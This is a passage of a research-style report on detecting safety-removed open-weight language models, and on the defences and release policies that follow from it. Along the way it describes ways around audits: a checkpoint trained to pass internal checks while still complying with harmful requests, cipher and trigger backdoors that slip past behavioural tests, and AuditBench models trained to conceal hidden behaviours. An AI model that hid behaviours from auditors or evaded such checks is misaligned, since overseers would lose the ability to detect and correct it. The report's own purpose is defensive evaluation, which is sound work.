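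A valid signature shows where a model came from but doesn't show how it behaves. Mistral's official 7B chat model would pass a signature check and still comply with most harmful requests. Hurtado suggests also auditing the reference, though he hasn't tested this. Testing the reference's behaviour would serve the same purpose, and a platform would need to do it only once for each official model.

Many candidates don't come with a known parent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights. These methods can suggest which original to fetch, but *Training Leaves Traces* warns that similar weights alone do not prove that one model descends from another. The auditor would still have to get the suggested original from its developer and confirm that it is authentic.

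Even with an authentic reference, the audit isn't secure against a determined owner. Hurtado trained one small model to pass both signals while still complying with harmful requests.

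## Running an audit and interpreting a flag

A checkpoint trained to pass the internal checks still answers harmful requests, so an audit should always include a behavioural test. It makes sense to start by comparing files, though, because this takes little compute and can clear a checkpoint before anyone has to run it.

### The order of checks

The auditor first gets the original model from its developer and verifies the signature, which is possible only if the developer signed the release. Verification takes little more than hashing the files, and the auditor does it only once for each original. It can't detect removed refusal by itself, but it makes the later comparisons trustworthy.

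Next, the auditor hashes the candidate's files and compares the hashes with those of the original. This needs no graphics card and takes about as long as reading the files from disk. If every file matches, including the configuration and chat template, the auditor only has to check the software that runs the model. If the weights differ, hashing each matrix separately shows which matrices differ.

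In the weight comparison that follows, an auditor should measure the matrices that changed. Hurtado examines only the two matrices per layer that write to the residual stream. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned most of their models in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* with adapters that change only two other matrices in the attention part. In such a checkpoint, the matrices Hurtado examines are identical to the original's, so his weight share would be zero divided by zero.

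Comparing weights requires the original model and enough disk space for both models. It doesn't require a graphics card, because a program can load one pair of matrices at a time. Computing Hurtado's share requires only the largest singular value and the sum of the squared entries, so the program can skip the full decomposition. The comparison works well for abliteration but is less certain for fine-tunes.

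Bao and colleagues designed a weight check for fine-tunes, called TRACE. For each base model, they trained reference checkpoints of three kinds: some to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them and some to do ordinary tasks. They averaged the weight changes within each group. Let $\mu_C$ be the average for compliance and $\mu_N$ the midpoint of the other two averages. TRACE then finds the non-negative amounts of each that best reproduce the candidate's own weight change:

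$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}$$

If the best fit uses 0.6 of the compliance average and 0.2 of the other, the score $s$ is 0.75. A high score means the change resembles training to comply.

Unlike the weight share, TRACE can distinguish weakening refusal from strengthening it. In one test, pairs of checkpoints were trained on the same prompts with the same settings, one on compliant answers and the other on refusals. TRACE separated them with an AUROC of 0.988, compared with 0.566 for a check adapted from WeightWatch. Across four test settings, TRACE's AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. The lowest figure came from checkpoints trained on the same kind of data as the references, which should have been the easiest case.

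TRACE recognises only the kinds of training for which it has references. Its AUROC on backdoored models was 0.232, worse than chance, and rose to 0.721 only after the researchers added backdoored models to the references. They did not test abliterated models. Each base model also needs its own references. Four to eight references of each kind worked nearly as well as the full set of 16, so an auditor would need 12 to 24 training runs before the first audit.

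The activation scan comes next because it requires running the model. AMS takes less than a minute, but a fine-tune such as DarkIdol can pass it.

A different kind of scan compares the two models' activations on the same prompts, without needing the prompts labeled as harmful or harmless. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) filters the difference through a sparse autoencoder to remove changes of style. On a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the method detected fine-tuning in which only 1% of the examples contained harmful medical advice, with an AUROC of 1.000. But the AUROC was about 0.82 on SmolLM2 1.7B with 5% harmful examples, and between 0.82 and 0.86 on the Qwen model when it was fine-tuned with small adapters. When Bao and colleagues tried the method on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it scored between 0.66 and 0.73. They also used small adapters, which may explain part of the drop.

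The behavioural test takes longest, up to an hour for a full run of HarmBench. Judging the answers costs little. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) reports that having ChatGPT judge 2,000 answers from 20 models cost $5.07, or about 25 cents per model. A person should then read the answers of any checkpoint still under suspicion.

The table shows what each check can be expected to find. "Weights" and "activations" refer to checks on the downloaded checkpoint.

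| Kind of removal | File hashes | Weights | Activations | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abliteration | Show a change | Usually flagged | Sometimes flagged | Usually flagged |
| Uncensored fine-tune | Show a change | Sometimes flagged | Sometimes flagged | Usually flagged |
| Adapter in a separate file | Match if the adapter is left out | Only with the adapter merged | Only with the adapter loaded | Only with the adapter loaded |
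| Merge with an uncensored model | Show a change | Uncertain | Uncertain | Usually flagged |
| Loss of refusal on one subject or after a trigger | Show a change | Uncertain | Only if the prompts cover it | Only if the prompts cover it |
| Steering at run time | Match | Nothing to find | Nothing to find | Only on the deployed system |

No check of the file covers steering, so a firm that deploys the model has to check the running system too.

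### How often a flag is right

On model families left out of calibration, Hurtado's audit caught 90% of altered checkpoints and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. At those rates, if a platform ran it on 10,000 uploads, of which 1% were altered and the rest harmless, it would flag 90 altered uploads and about 1,089 harmless ones.

| | Altered | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,089 | 1,179 |
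| Passed | 10 | 8,811 | 8,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,179 flags are right, or about 8%. With a detection rate $d$, a false positive rate $f$ and a share $p$ of altered uploads, the general formula is

$$P(\text{altered} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

If half of the uploads are altered, the audit flags 4,500 altered checkpoints and 550 harmless ones, so about 89% of the flags are correct. A flag multiplies the odds of alteration by 0.90/0.11, or about 8, whatever the odds were before. A flag is more likely to be correct than not only if at least 11% of the checkpoints are altered.

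The share on Hugging Face appears to be much lower. 10a Labs found 12,182 model repositories associated with removed safeguards. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models, counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026. The share is therefore about 0.5%, and at that rate only about 4% of flags would be correct. The share among language models must be higher, because the total includes models for images, sound and other purposes. But most of the 12,182 are openly labelled, and the share among unlabelled checkpoints is unknown.

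The error rates are also uncertain. The interval for the false positive rate runs from 3% to 22%, so if 1% of uploads are altered, between 4% and 23% of flags could be correct. Catching all 100 altered uploads would raise the share of correct flags only from 7.6% to 8.4%. Reducing the false positive rate to 1% instead would raise it to 48%.

A platform that blocked every flagged upload would therefore block about 12 harmless models for each altered one. Hurtado recommends reviewing flagged models rather than rejecting them. But at half an hour per case, reviewing 1,179 flags by hand would take about 590 hours and turn up 90 altered models.

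A behavioural test before the manual review would shorten the list. If all 90 altered models and 5% of the harmless ones failed the test, 144 models would remain, and 62% of them would be altered. The 5% is an assumption, and the real result could be worse because the two checks may make the same mistakes.

Reviewers can also start with the originals that other accounts copy most. 10a Labs traced about 1,800 compressed copies to 192 originals from a single producer, so one confirmed result may apply to nine or ten copies if the platform can link them. The platform still could not remove copies hosted elsewhere, such as on Ollama, a separate registry from which many applications load models.

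The chance that a model that passes has been altered also depends on its source. If 1% of a source's uploads are altered, about 0.1% of those that pass are altered, and if half are altered, the figure rises to about 10%. A firm that gets a model from an account known for uncensored versions should therefore test the model's answers even if the internal checks find nothing.

### What a behavioural test misses

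System prompts and filters can hide missing refusal, and so can the choice of test questions. *Cleave* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports altered models that had lost refusal only for cybersecurity. They still refused up to 99% of requests in routine safety checks, and the existing weight checks tested did not detect them.

A behavioural test can detect refusal removed on a single subject if it covers many subjects and scores each separately. Suppose a test has ten questions on each of ten subjects, and the original model answers two of the 100. A candidate that answers all ten questions on hacking but otherwise behaves like the original would score about 12 out of 100, which could pass for slightly weak safety training. Slightly weak training would not explain a separate score of ten out of ten on hacking.

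Separate scores don't help with secret triggers, or with a model trained to answer harmful requests only when they arrive in a code. A normal refusal rate is weak evidence of how such a model behaves when its owner uses the code.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Parekh argues that harmful fine-tuning doesn't show in a model's answers until the share of harmful examples reaches 7.5%. That threshold may be partly due to his test, which used only 30 prompts. If a behaviour appears in 3% of answers, a test of that size would miss it about 40% of the time. Using more prompts, and collecting several answers to each, would lower the threshold but take more compute.

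### What auditing agents add

An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another model by choosing its own questions and following up on the answers. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built one for companies that let customers fine-tune closed models. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and could question both the original and fine-tuned models, run a benchmark of 330 harmful prompts, and read the customer's training data. It then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

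The researchers tested it on eight harmful fine-tunes from earlier studies and five harmless ones, all versions of OpenAI's GPT models. Most of the eight looked fairly safe when asked harmful questions directly, and gave harmful answers only when asked in a particular way, such as in a cipher or after a trigger. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools.

| Tools available to the agent | Detection at a 1% false positive rate |
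|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Questions and training data | 20.3% |
| Questions, training data and a benchmark it could adapt | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus data summaries and a programming tool | 56.2% |

The training data helped because, after reading a few examples written in a cipher, the agent could ask a harmful question in the same cipher and decode the reply. A public repository rarely has a model's training data, so the results of an agent working for one would be closer to the first two rows. But those rows probably understate how well an agent would detect ordinary refusal removal, because an abliterated or uncensored model typically answers harmful requests without a cipher.

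The 1% false positive rate comes from 100 audits of five harmless models, so it represents a single false alarm. Some high scores for harmless models were partly justified. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri, for example, sometimes failed to refuse harmful questions, though its answers were not very useful or coherent.

If the 1% false-positive rate held up, the full agent would catch 56 of the 100 altered checkpoints among 10,000 uploads and wrongly flag 99 harmless ones. About 36% of its flags would be right, compared with 8% for Hurtado's audit, although it would miss many more altered models. The two figures come from different kinds of alteration, so they don't show which method is better. Still, they suggest using an agent as a second step, after a check that takes less compute has reduced the number of candidates.

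An audit using only questions and training data took several minutes and cost about $1. Running ten of these audits and giving the reports to another agent, which could investigate further, raised detection from 5.6% to 49.4% with no false alarms. That would cost at least $10 per model, which is reasonable for a flagged checkpoint but expensive for every upload.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested which tools most help an agent investigate a model. They trained 56 models, mainly versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and at the end of each run made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

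With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used another language model to write many varied text openings, had the model under test continue them, and gave the agent all the results. The logit lens helped little on any type of model, and one form of steering meant to make models more honest reduced success to 22.3%.

The lens result in *AuditBench* doesn't show how useful the lens is for detecting missing refusal, because that was not one of the 14 behaviours tested. The agent received readings from one layer on 50 general prompts, with no reference model for comparison, whereas an auditor checking for missing refusal knows which words to look for and which requests should produce them. The main test also included no unaltered models, so it gives no false positive rate.

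In both studies, agents did better when they had a hint about what to look for or a tool that produced many examples. A weight comparison might provide such a hint. If it finds a narrow change but the model refuses every plain request, an agent could use the strongest directions of the change to choose topics to ask about. Neither study tested this combination.

### Do the results apply to today's largest models?

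Most of the evidence comes from models that are small by current standards. Messenger's largest model had 9 billion parameters, Parekh's had 2 billion, and Bao and colleagues' had 32 billion. Hurtado's workstation probably limited him to smaller models too. Sheshadri and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model, but they tested agents rather than a check for removed refusal.

Model size mainly affects the time and hardware an audit needs. A model with 320 billion parameters takes up 640 GB at 16 bits per weight, compared with 16 GB for one with 8 billion. Reading both the original and the candidate at the larger size takes about 21 minutes at one gigabyte per second, and a weight comparison can still process one matrix at a time. Scanning activations is harder because it requires running the model, which at this size normally takes several data-centre graphics cards.

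Many of the newest open-weight models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one. A router sends each token to a few of them. The experts still write to a shared residual stream, so the measurements described earlier remain possible. But each layer now has many MLP output matrices, and if someone changed only a few, an average over all of them could hide the change. A weight comparison should report the most suspicious matrices as well as the average. An activation scan could also miss a changed expert if the router sent it no tokens from the test prompts.

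Huang and colleagues come closest to testing at this scale, with a study of five models of 7 to 320 billion parameters, four of them mixtures of experts. They propose an audit that compares the weight changes in different matrices of the same layer and runs without a graphics card. They report that it caught every altered checkpoint and flagged no harmless ones, both on their own edits and on 44 public checkpoints.

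That is encouraging, but 44 checkpoints are too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even if all 44 had been harmless, seeing no false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. If 1% of uploads were altered and the audit caught all of them, a 7% false positive rate would still mean that only about one in eight flagged models had been altered.

Some companies already test models that their customers have altered. Egler and colleagues cite safety evaluations that OpenAI and Microsoft run on models fine-tuned through their own services, where the provider has the original model and the training data and controls deployment. Huang and colleagues write that public repositories vet uploads with quick behavioural tests and scans of the weights, but they don't describe any particular repository's procedure. Thousands of models that openly advertise their lack of refusal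 have remained available on Hugging Face, whatever checks it runs.

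## What this means for releasing weights

A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so it has to judge in advance what they might do with the model. The ease of removing refusal affects that judgement through a short argument:

1. Anyone who holds the weights can remove refusal cheaply.
2. The developer cannot observe copies that run elsewhere.
3. Hosting platforms can catch known kinds of removal if their reference model is authentic, but they miss others.
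4. A developer should therefore assess a model before release as if it had no refusal.

The conclusion is about how to test a model. It doesn't settle whether to release one, because removing refusal from a model that can't do anything dangerous doesn't make it more of a threat.

### Do the premises hold?

There is strong evidence that removing refusal is cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost for one of the most capable Chinese open-weight models at "a few thousand dollars in compute". The head of an AI security company told WXXI News that a laptop costing about $400 is enough for smaller models.

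OpenAI removed refusal from its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a short extra training stage brought refusal of unsafe prompts close to 0%. The model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Running the largest open-weight models also requires hardware that most private users don't have, although they can rent it or use a service that hosts an altered model. Removing refusal doesn't teach a model anything new. Someone who wants to add dangerous skills has to train it further, which takes more money and expertise than removing refusal does.

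There is also good evidence that developers can't observe copies of their models. During its seven-month investigation, the House committee had to request documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, to learn how they used Chinese models. Developers do see what passes through their own APIs. Some new Chinese licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so the developer knows who those users are. But a licence doesn't show whether a user has removed refusal, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to apply for one.

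Platform checks are the least certain part of the argument, since Hurtado's audit missed a tenth of the altered checkpoints and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the harmless ones. But the conclusion doesn't depend on their accuracy, because even a perfect check would cover only what people upload. Someone could still download the official model, remove refusal at home and never upload the result. A perfect check would mainly stop people from getting an altered model without doing the work themselves, and automated tools have made that work easy.

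Refusal still matters when assessing a model because most people who run an official release don't alter it. Its refusals affect the answers they get, including when someone in a crisis asks about self-harm. A developer therefore needs to test the model both with and without refusal.

Testing a model with its refusal removed may also underestimate the risk, because an attacker can train the model further. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to consider all the variants others could make from a release by fine-tuning, steering, merging and other methods. It treats testing for dangerous capabilities after hostile fine-tuning as necessary before release.

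### Testing the worst case

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss tried to estimate what a capable attacker could get from the model. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first removed refusal, then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another for hacking exercises.

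On one set of written biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered version scored above human experts on those questions, but did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had made training data specifically for that task.

They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. For biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The hacking version did worse than o3.

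The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the release decision: whether an attacker could train the model to reach "High", and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field. Another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

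Wallace and colleagues didn't give any of the competing open models the training they gave gpt-oss, so their comparison understates what an attacker could get from those models and makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. On the other hand, OpenAI was judging its own product. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method, but its review covered only biological, chemical and cyber risks and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

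Comparing each release with existing open models can also let dangerous capabilities build up in small steps. If ten developers each release a model that scores 3 points higher on a dangerous task than the best one before it, each can call its own contribution small, but together they have raised the score by 30 points. A fixed limit such as OpenAI's "High" prevents this if developers keep to it, so a worst-case test should report the absolute result as well as the difference.

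At least two developers carried out similar tests in 2026. The American company Thinking Machines Lab describes in its report *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) how it assessed its Inkling models with internal tests, a fine-tuning study of their worst-case capabilities and tests by four outside organisations. One of the four, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous knowledge in chemistry, biology, radiology, nuclear technology and hacking. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It considers such a finding important but not sufficient, since a model can also make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use.

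The makers of Apertus, a Swiss open model, abliterate their release candidates. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), they test the abliterated and original versions side by side to see whether they will help with weapons, disinformation, child sexual abuse and other misuse. They test in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, which is useful because refusal is often weaker outside English. Swiss government laboratories and a security company also get early access. Testing an abliterated version costs much less than OpenAI's method, but it shows only what the model can already do, not what someone could train it to do.

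No worst-case test can cover everything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering. People may also find better ways to use a model after its release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a worst-case test finds a dangerous capability, the developer can try to remove the capability instead of relying on refusal, for example by filtering the training data. A model that wasn't trained on text about how to do something can't explain it from memory, whether or not it refuses.

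*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by removing text related to biological hazards from a model's initial training data. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, the model was more than 10 times as resistant to learning that material through later fine-tuning as models protected by methods applied after training. Those methods include unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. The *Singapore Consensus* also reports that the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. If that is the baseline, ten times as much is several thousand steps, so an attack would take more fine-tuning but would still be possible.

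OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered harmful material from the training data and roughly halved the amount from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to comply, did the same with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without the same reduction, and compared the two. Gpt-oss did no worse on biology than its general ability would predict, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". The results don't necessarily conflict, because halving the biology data still leaves a lot to learn from, while *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove a narrower subject.

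Filtering also can't stop a model from using information it finds while answering. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to browse the web partly because it had earlier found that browsing substantially improved results on tests of biological risk. A filtered model with the same tool could look up some of what it never learned, as long as the information is public and the model understands it.

The method probably suits biology better than hacking. Thinking Machines Lab hopes to reduce dangerous capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge, but calls this an active research question. Finding software flaws takes the same programming ability that ordinary users want, so a developer can't filter out all of that ability without making the model worse at the programming those users need.

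Filtering also has to happen before training, so a developer that wants one version for vetted researchers and another for the public would have to train twice. AE Studio (2026), an AI company, describes a method it developed with Anthropic to avoid the second training run. During training, the method puts chosen kinds of dangerous knowledge into separate modules, which the developer can remove before release. One such model matched several separately trained models at every size tested, and simulated attackers failed to train the knowledge back in. These claims come from a press release, so they need independent testing.

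### Making refusal harder to remove

A developer can also try to protect refusal with AMRA, a defence proposed in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026). Abliteration depends on finding the refusal direction by comparing average activations. AMRA edits the weights so that the refusal signal takes the form of random vectors, and adjusts the later layers to respond to them. Comparing averages should then yield a direction that is less useful for abliteration.

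Truong measured a refusal score before and after abliteration:

| Model | Version | Before abliteration | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Unprotected | 10.03 | 5.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | With AMRA | 10.24 | 7.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Unprotected | 7.12 | −16.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | With AMRA | 7.20 | −1.31 |

A higher score means more refusal. AMRA raised the abliterated Llama's score by 2.16 points, which are not percentage points because the scale has no fixed minimum or maximum. Abliteration lowered Llama's score by 4.34 without AMRA and by 2.39 with it, so the defence prevented about 45% of the loss. On Gemma, it prevented about 63%, but the score still ended below zero.

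The protection also damaged Gemma, whose accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. Llama lost only 1.4 points. Truong reports that both models gave harmful answers 1% to 2% of the time, with and without AMRA. These rates were probably measured before abliteration, because an unprotected model would answer far more harmful requests afterwards. If so, the study doesn't show how many harmful requests a protected model answers after abliteration, which is what a developer needs to know.

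A second defence, INSEP, performed better in a larger test. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (*INSEP*, 2026) trained models so that their activations on harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, while keeping their refusals and ordinary answers the same. Removing that direction should then have little effect on refusal. They compared INSEP with six other defences, including AMRA, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They tried four kinds of weight edit and an attack that forces the model to begin its answer by agreeing.

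A model can seem safe after an attack because it produces nonsense. To account for this, they combined several measures into one score:

$$\text{composite} = (1-H)\times B\times \min\left(1, \frac{K}{K_0}\right)$$

$H$ is the average harm score over the five attacks, where 0 means no compliance and 1 means full compliance. $B$ is the lowest of three scores for coherent text, direct answers and not refusing harmless requests. $K$ is the protected model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and $K_0$ is the original model's accuracy. The results for Qwen2.5 7B show why the extra terms matter:

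| Version | Average harm | Lowest behaviour score | MMLU accuracy | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Unprotected | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| AMRA | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

AMRA had the lowest harm, but only because about half of its answers were incoherent or missed the question. Averaged over the models tested, its composite score was 0.378, compared with 0.469 for no protection and 0.799 for INSEP. The comparison may be unfair to AMRA because Truong chose its settings separately for each of his two models, while Brugere and colleagues used default settings on different models.

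INSEP has gaps too. Its composite score on Mistral 7B was only 0.629. Brugere and colleagues did not test it against harmful fine-tuning, or against an attacker who uses more advanced methods to find a new refusal direction in the protected model. They describe the defence as a way to make attacks harder, not as a guarantee. Neither defence can help a model whose unprotected weights are already public, because an attacker can start from those.

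These defences could also interfere with the checks that auditors use. INSEP's training reduces a quantity $d$, the squared gap between harmful and harmless activations divided by the sum of their variances. AMS measures nearly the same thing, and for the same activations

$$\text{separation} = \sqrt{2d}$$

If protection lowered $d$ from 18 to 0.5, the separation would fall from 6 to 1, and AMS would rate the model critical even though it still refused. Hurtado's gap ratio would also become less reliable, because a protected reference model might have almost no gap to compare with. The actual effect depends on the layers and prompts, and nobody seems to have measured it. A developer that uses such a defence should sign the protected release and publish the readings from an intact copy, so that auditors don't mistake protection for tampering.

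*Fool's Gold* (2026) instead trains models to behave normally until someone removes refusal, and then to give plausible but wrong answers. The defence met the study's criteria on seven models and failed on Qwen3.5 9B. It complicates worst-case testing because a developer who abliterates such a model and gets useless answers may have shown only that the defence works against abliteration. An attacker who removed refusal in a way the training did not anticipate might still get correct answers.

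### How far open models trail closed ones

The risk from a release depends partly on how close open models are to the most capable closed ones. The *Singapore Consensus* puts the gap at only several months, citing a 2025 estimate by Emberson of the research group Epoch AI. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment commissioned by the British government, puts it at less than a year, according to WXXI News.

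The gap may be smaller or larger for particular skills. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model it did not release to the public, could find and exploit software flaws without human guidance. According to the House committee, an American developer had found by September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits at a comparable level. The committee concludes that open Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in some areas that matter to national security.

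That comparison covers one skill and comes from a company that competes with Zhipu. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, also called the model the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far.

If a closed model acquires a dangerous skill, refusal and monitoring can limit access to it until an open model has the same skill. A few months may be enough to patch important software, though many organisations take longer to install updates. For biological threats, Anthropic argues that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. A delay of several months would then help little unless work on the defences had already begun.

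### Whether to release

Supporters of open release point to benefits that a risk assessment can easily overlook. In July 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies urged Washington not to restrict open weights. Their letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), compares open models to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Thinking Machines Lab argues that without strong open models, knowledge of how to train and deploy strong models could become concentrated in a few companies.

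Releasing weights also helps safety research. The research on refusal directions and nearly all the tests of internal checks for missing refusal used open weights, because outsiders can't read a closed model's activations. Security teams also need models that don't refuse, as Hugging Face found when it had to investigate an attack on its servers. If an equally capable open model already exists, withholding another one does little to stop an attacker but denies these benefits to everyone else.

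That last point is weaker for a model more capable than any other open model, because withholding it could keep a dangerous skill out of reach for some months. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore argues for treating the most capable open models separately, and notes that even the ten most downloaded models differ greatly in what they can do. A small model for sorting emails doesn't need the same scrutiny as one that can write exploits. The paper also warns that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, particularly when nobody systematically tests open models before release.

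Thinking Machines Lab suggests a compromise in which developers release a model in stages, starting with monitored API access, fine-tuning on the developer's own servers and access for vetted defenders, then opening further as the evidence allows. The developer can stop at any stage before publishing the weights. The company recognises that defenders need access to capable models to prepare, but that every expansion of access also increases the number of people who could misuse them.

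Anthropic, which releases no weights for its main models, did not sign the letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei rejected accusations of trying to protect his company from competition. Anthropic instead wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to its own closed models.

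The public dispute makes the disagreement about testing look larger than it is. OpenAI signed the letter and had already run the worst-case study of gpt-oss. Thinking Machines Lab publishes weights and also tests what happens without guardrails. The disagreement is more about who sets the limit and whether a government can stop a release that exceeds it.

A third position puts duties on the companies that host or run models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test*, which presents research by Tech Against Terrorism, proposes testing resistance to abliteration before open release and extending obligations to inference providers, the companies that run models for customers. These obligations make more sense for providers than for repositories. Providers choose the model, have its weights and can add filters or suspend a customer. A repository would have to check millions of uploads,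 most of them harmless, and would wrongly flag many at current error rates.

Duties on hosts would also push some activity elsewhere. The developer of a popular tool for removing refusal told NPR that he is working to keep it available even if platforms take down abliterated models. He argues that unrestricted models should not be available only to the powerful. A removal policy could still reduce casual use, but model developers should still assume before release that refusal can be removed.

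### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from some documentation requirements, though they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Developers of these models must carry out adversarial tests, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't explicitly require them to test the model with refusal removed, but they probably can't assess the risks of an open release properly without doing so.

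People who remove refusal mostly fall outside these duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and abliteration uses almost none. A repository that stores a copy also falls outside them, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to providers.

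In the United States, federal testing before release is voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking leading developers to submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests. Agencies get up to 30 days to run them, according to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*. For an open model, these tests may be the government's only chance to find a problem while the developer can still withhold the weights, whereas the developer of a closed model can still fix problems found after release.

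Congress has considered stronger measures. *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI* (Nickel, 2026) describes a closed demonstration of abliterated models that House members attended in April 2026. Researchers supported by the Department of Homeland Security asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on a public celebration. The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one gave instructions. The demonstration showed that refusal was gone, but not whether the instructions would have worked or gone beyond what an attacker could find elsewhere, which a worst-case evaluation also has to determine.

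Several proposals followed:

- A bipartisan House draft in June would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans, undergo independent audits every six months and disclose their risk assessments before releasing a model. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also stop states from regulating how companies develop models for three years.
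- A House bill in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.
- Senate negotiators in September wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and the power to block unsafe models, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

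For open weights, when a government can act matters more than how strong its powers are. A shutdown order can stop a company's API, but it can't stop people from running copies on their own computers. The government could block a release beforehand if the developer is under American jurisdiction, but not if a foreign developer publishes its weights abroad. The revenue threshold in the June draft would also exempt smaller developers, even if their models were just as capable.

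The House committee's report of November 2026 concentrates on Chinese models. Its recommendations include building an American alternative, sharing information about threats and finding out which models companies are running. The last is closest to the checks auditors already use. The committee notes that people can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, so a company's list of suppliers may not show which models it runs. Comparing weights with signed originals could identify many of these derivatives.
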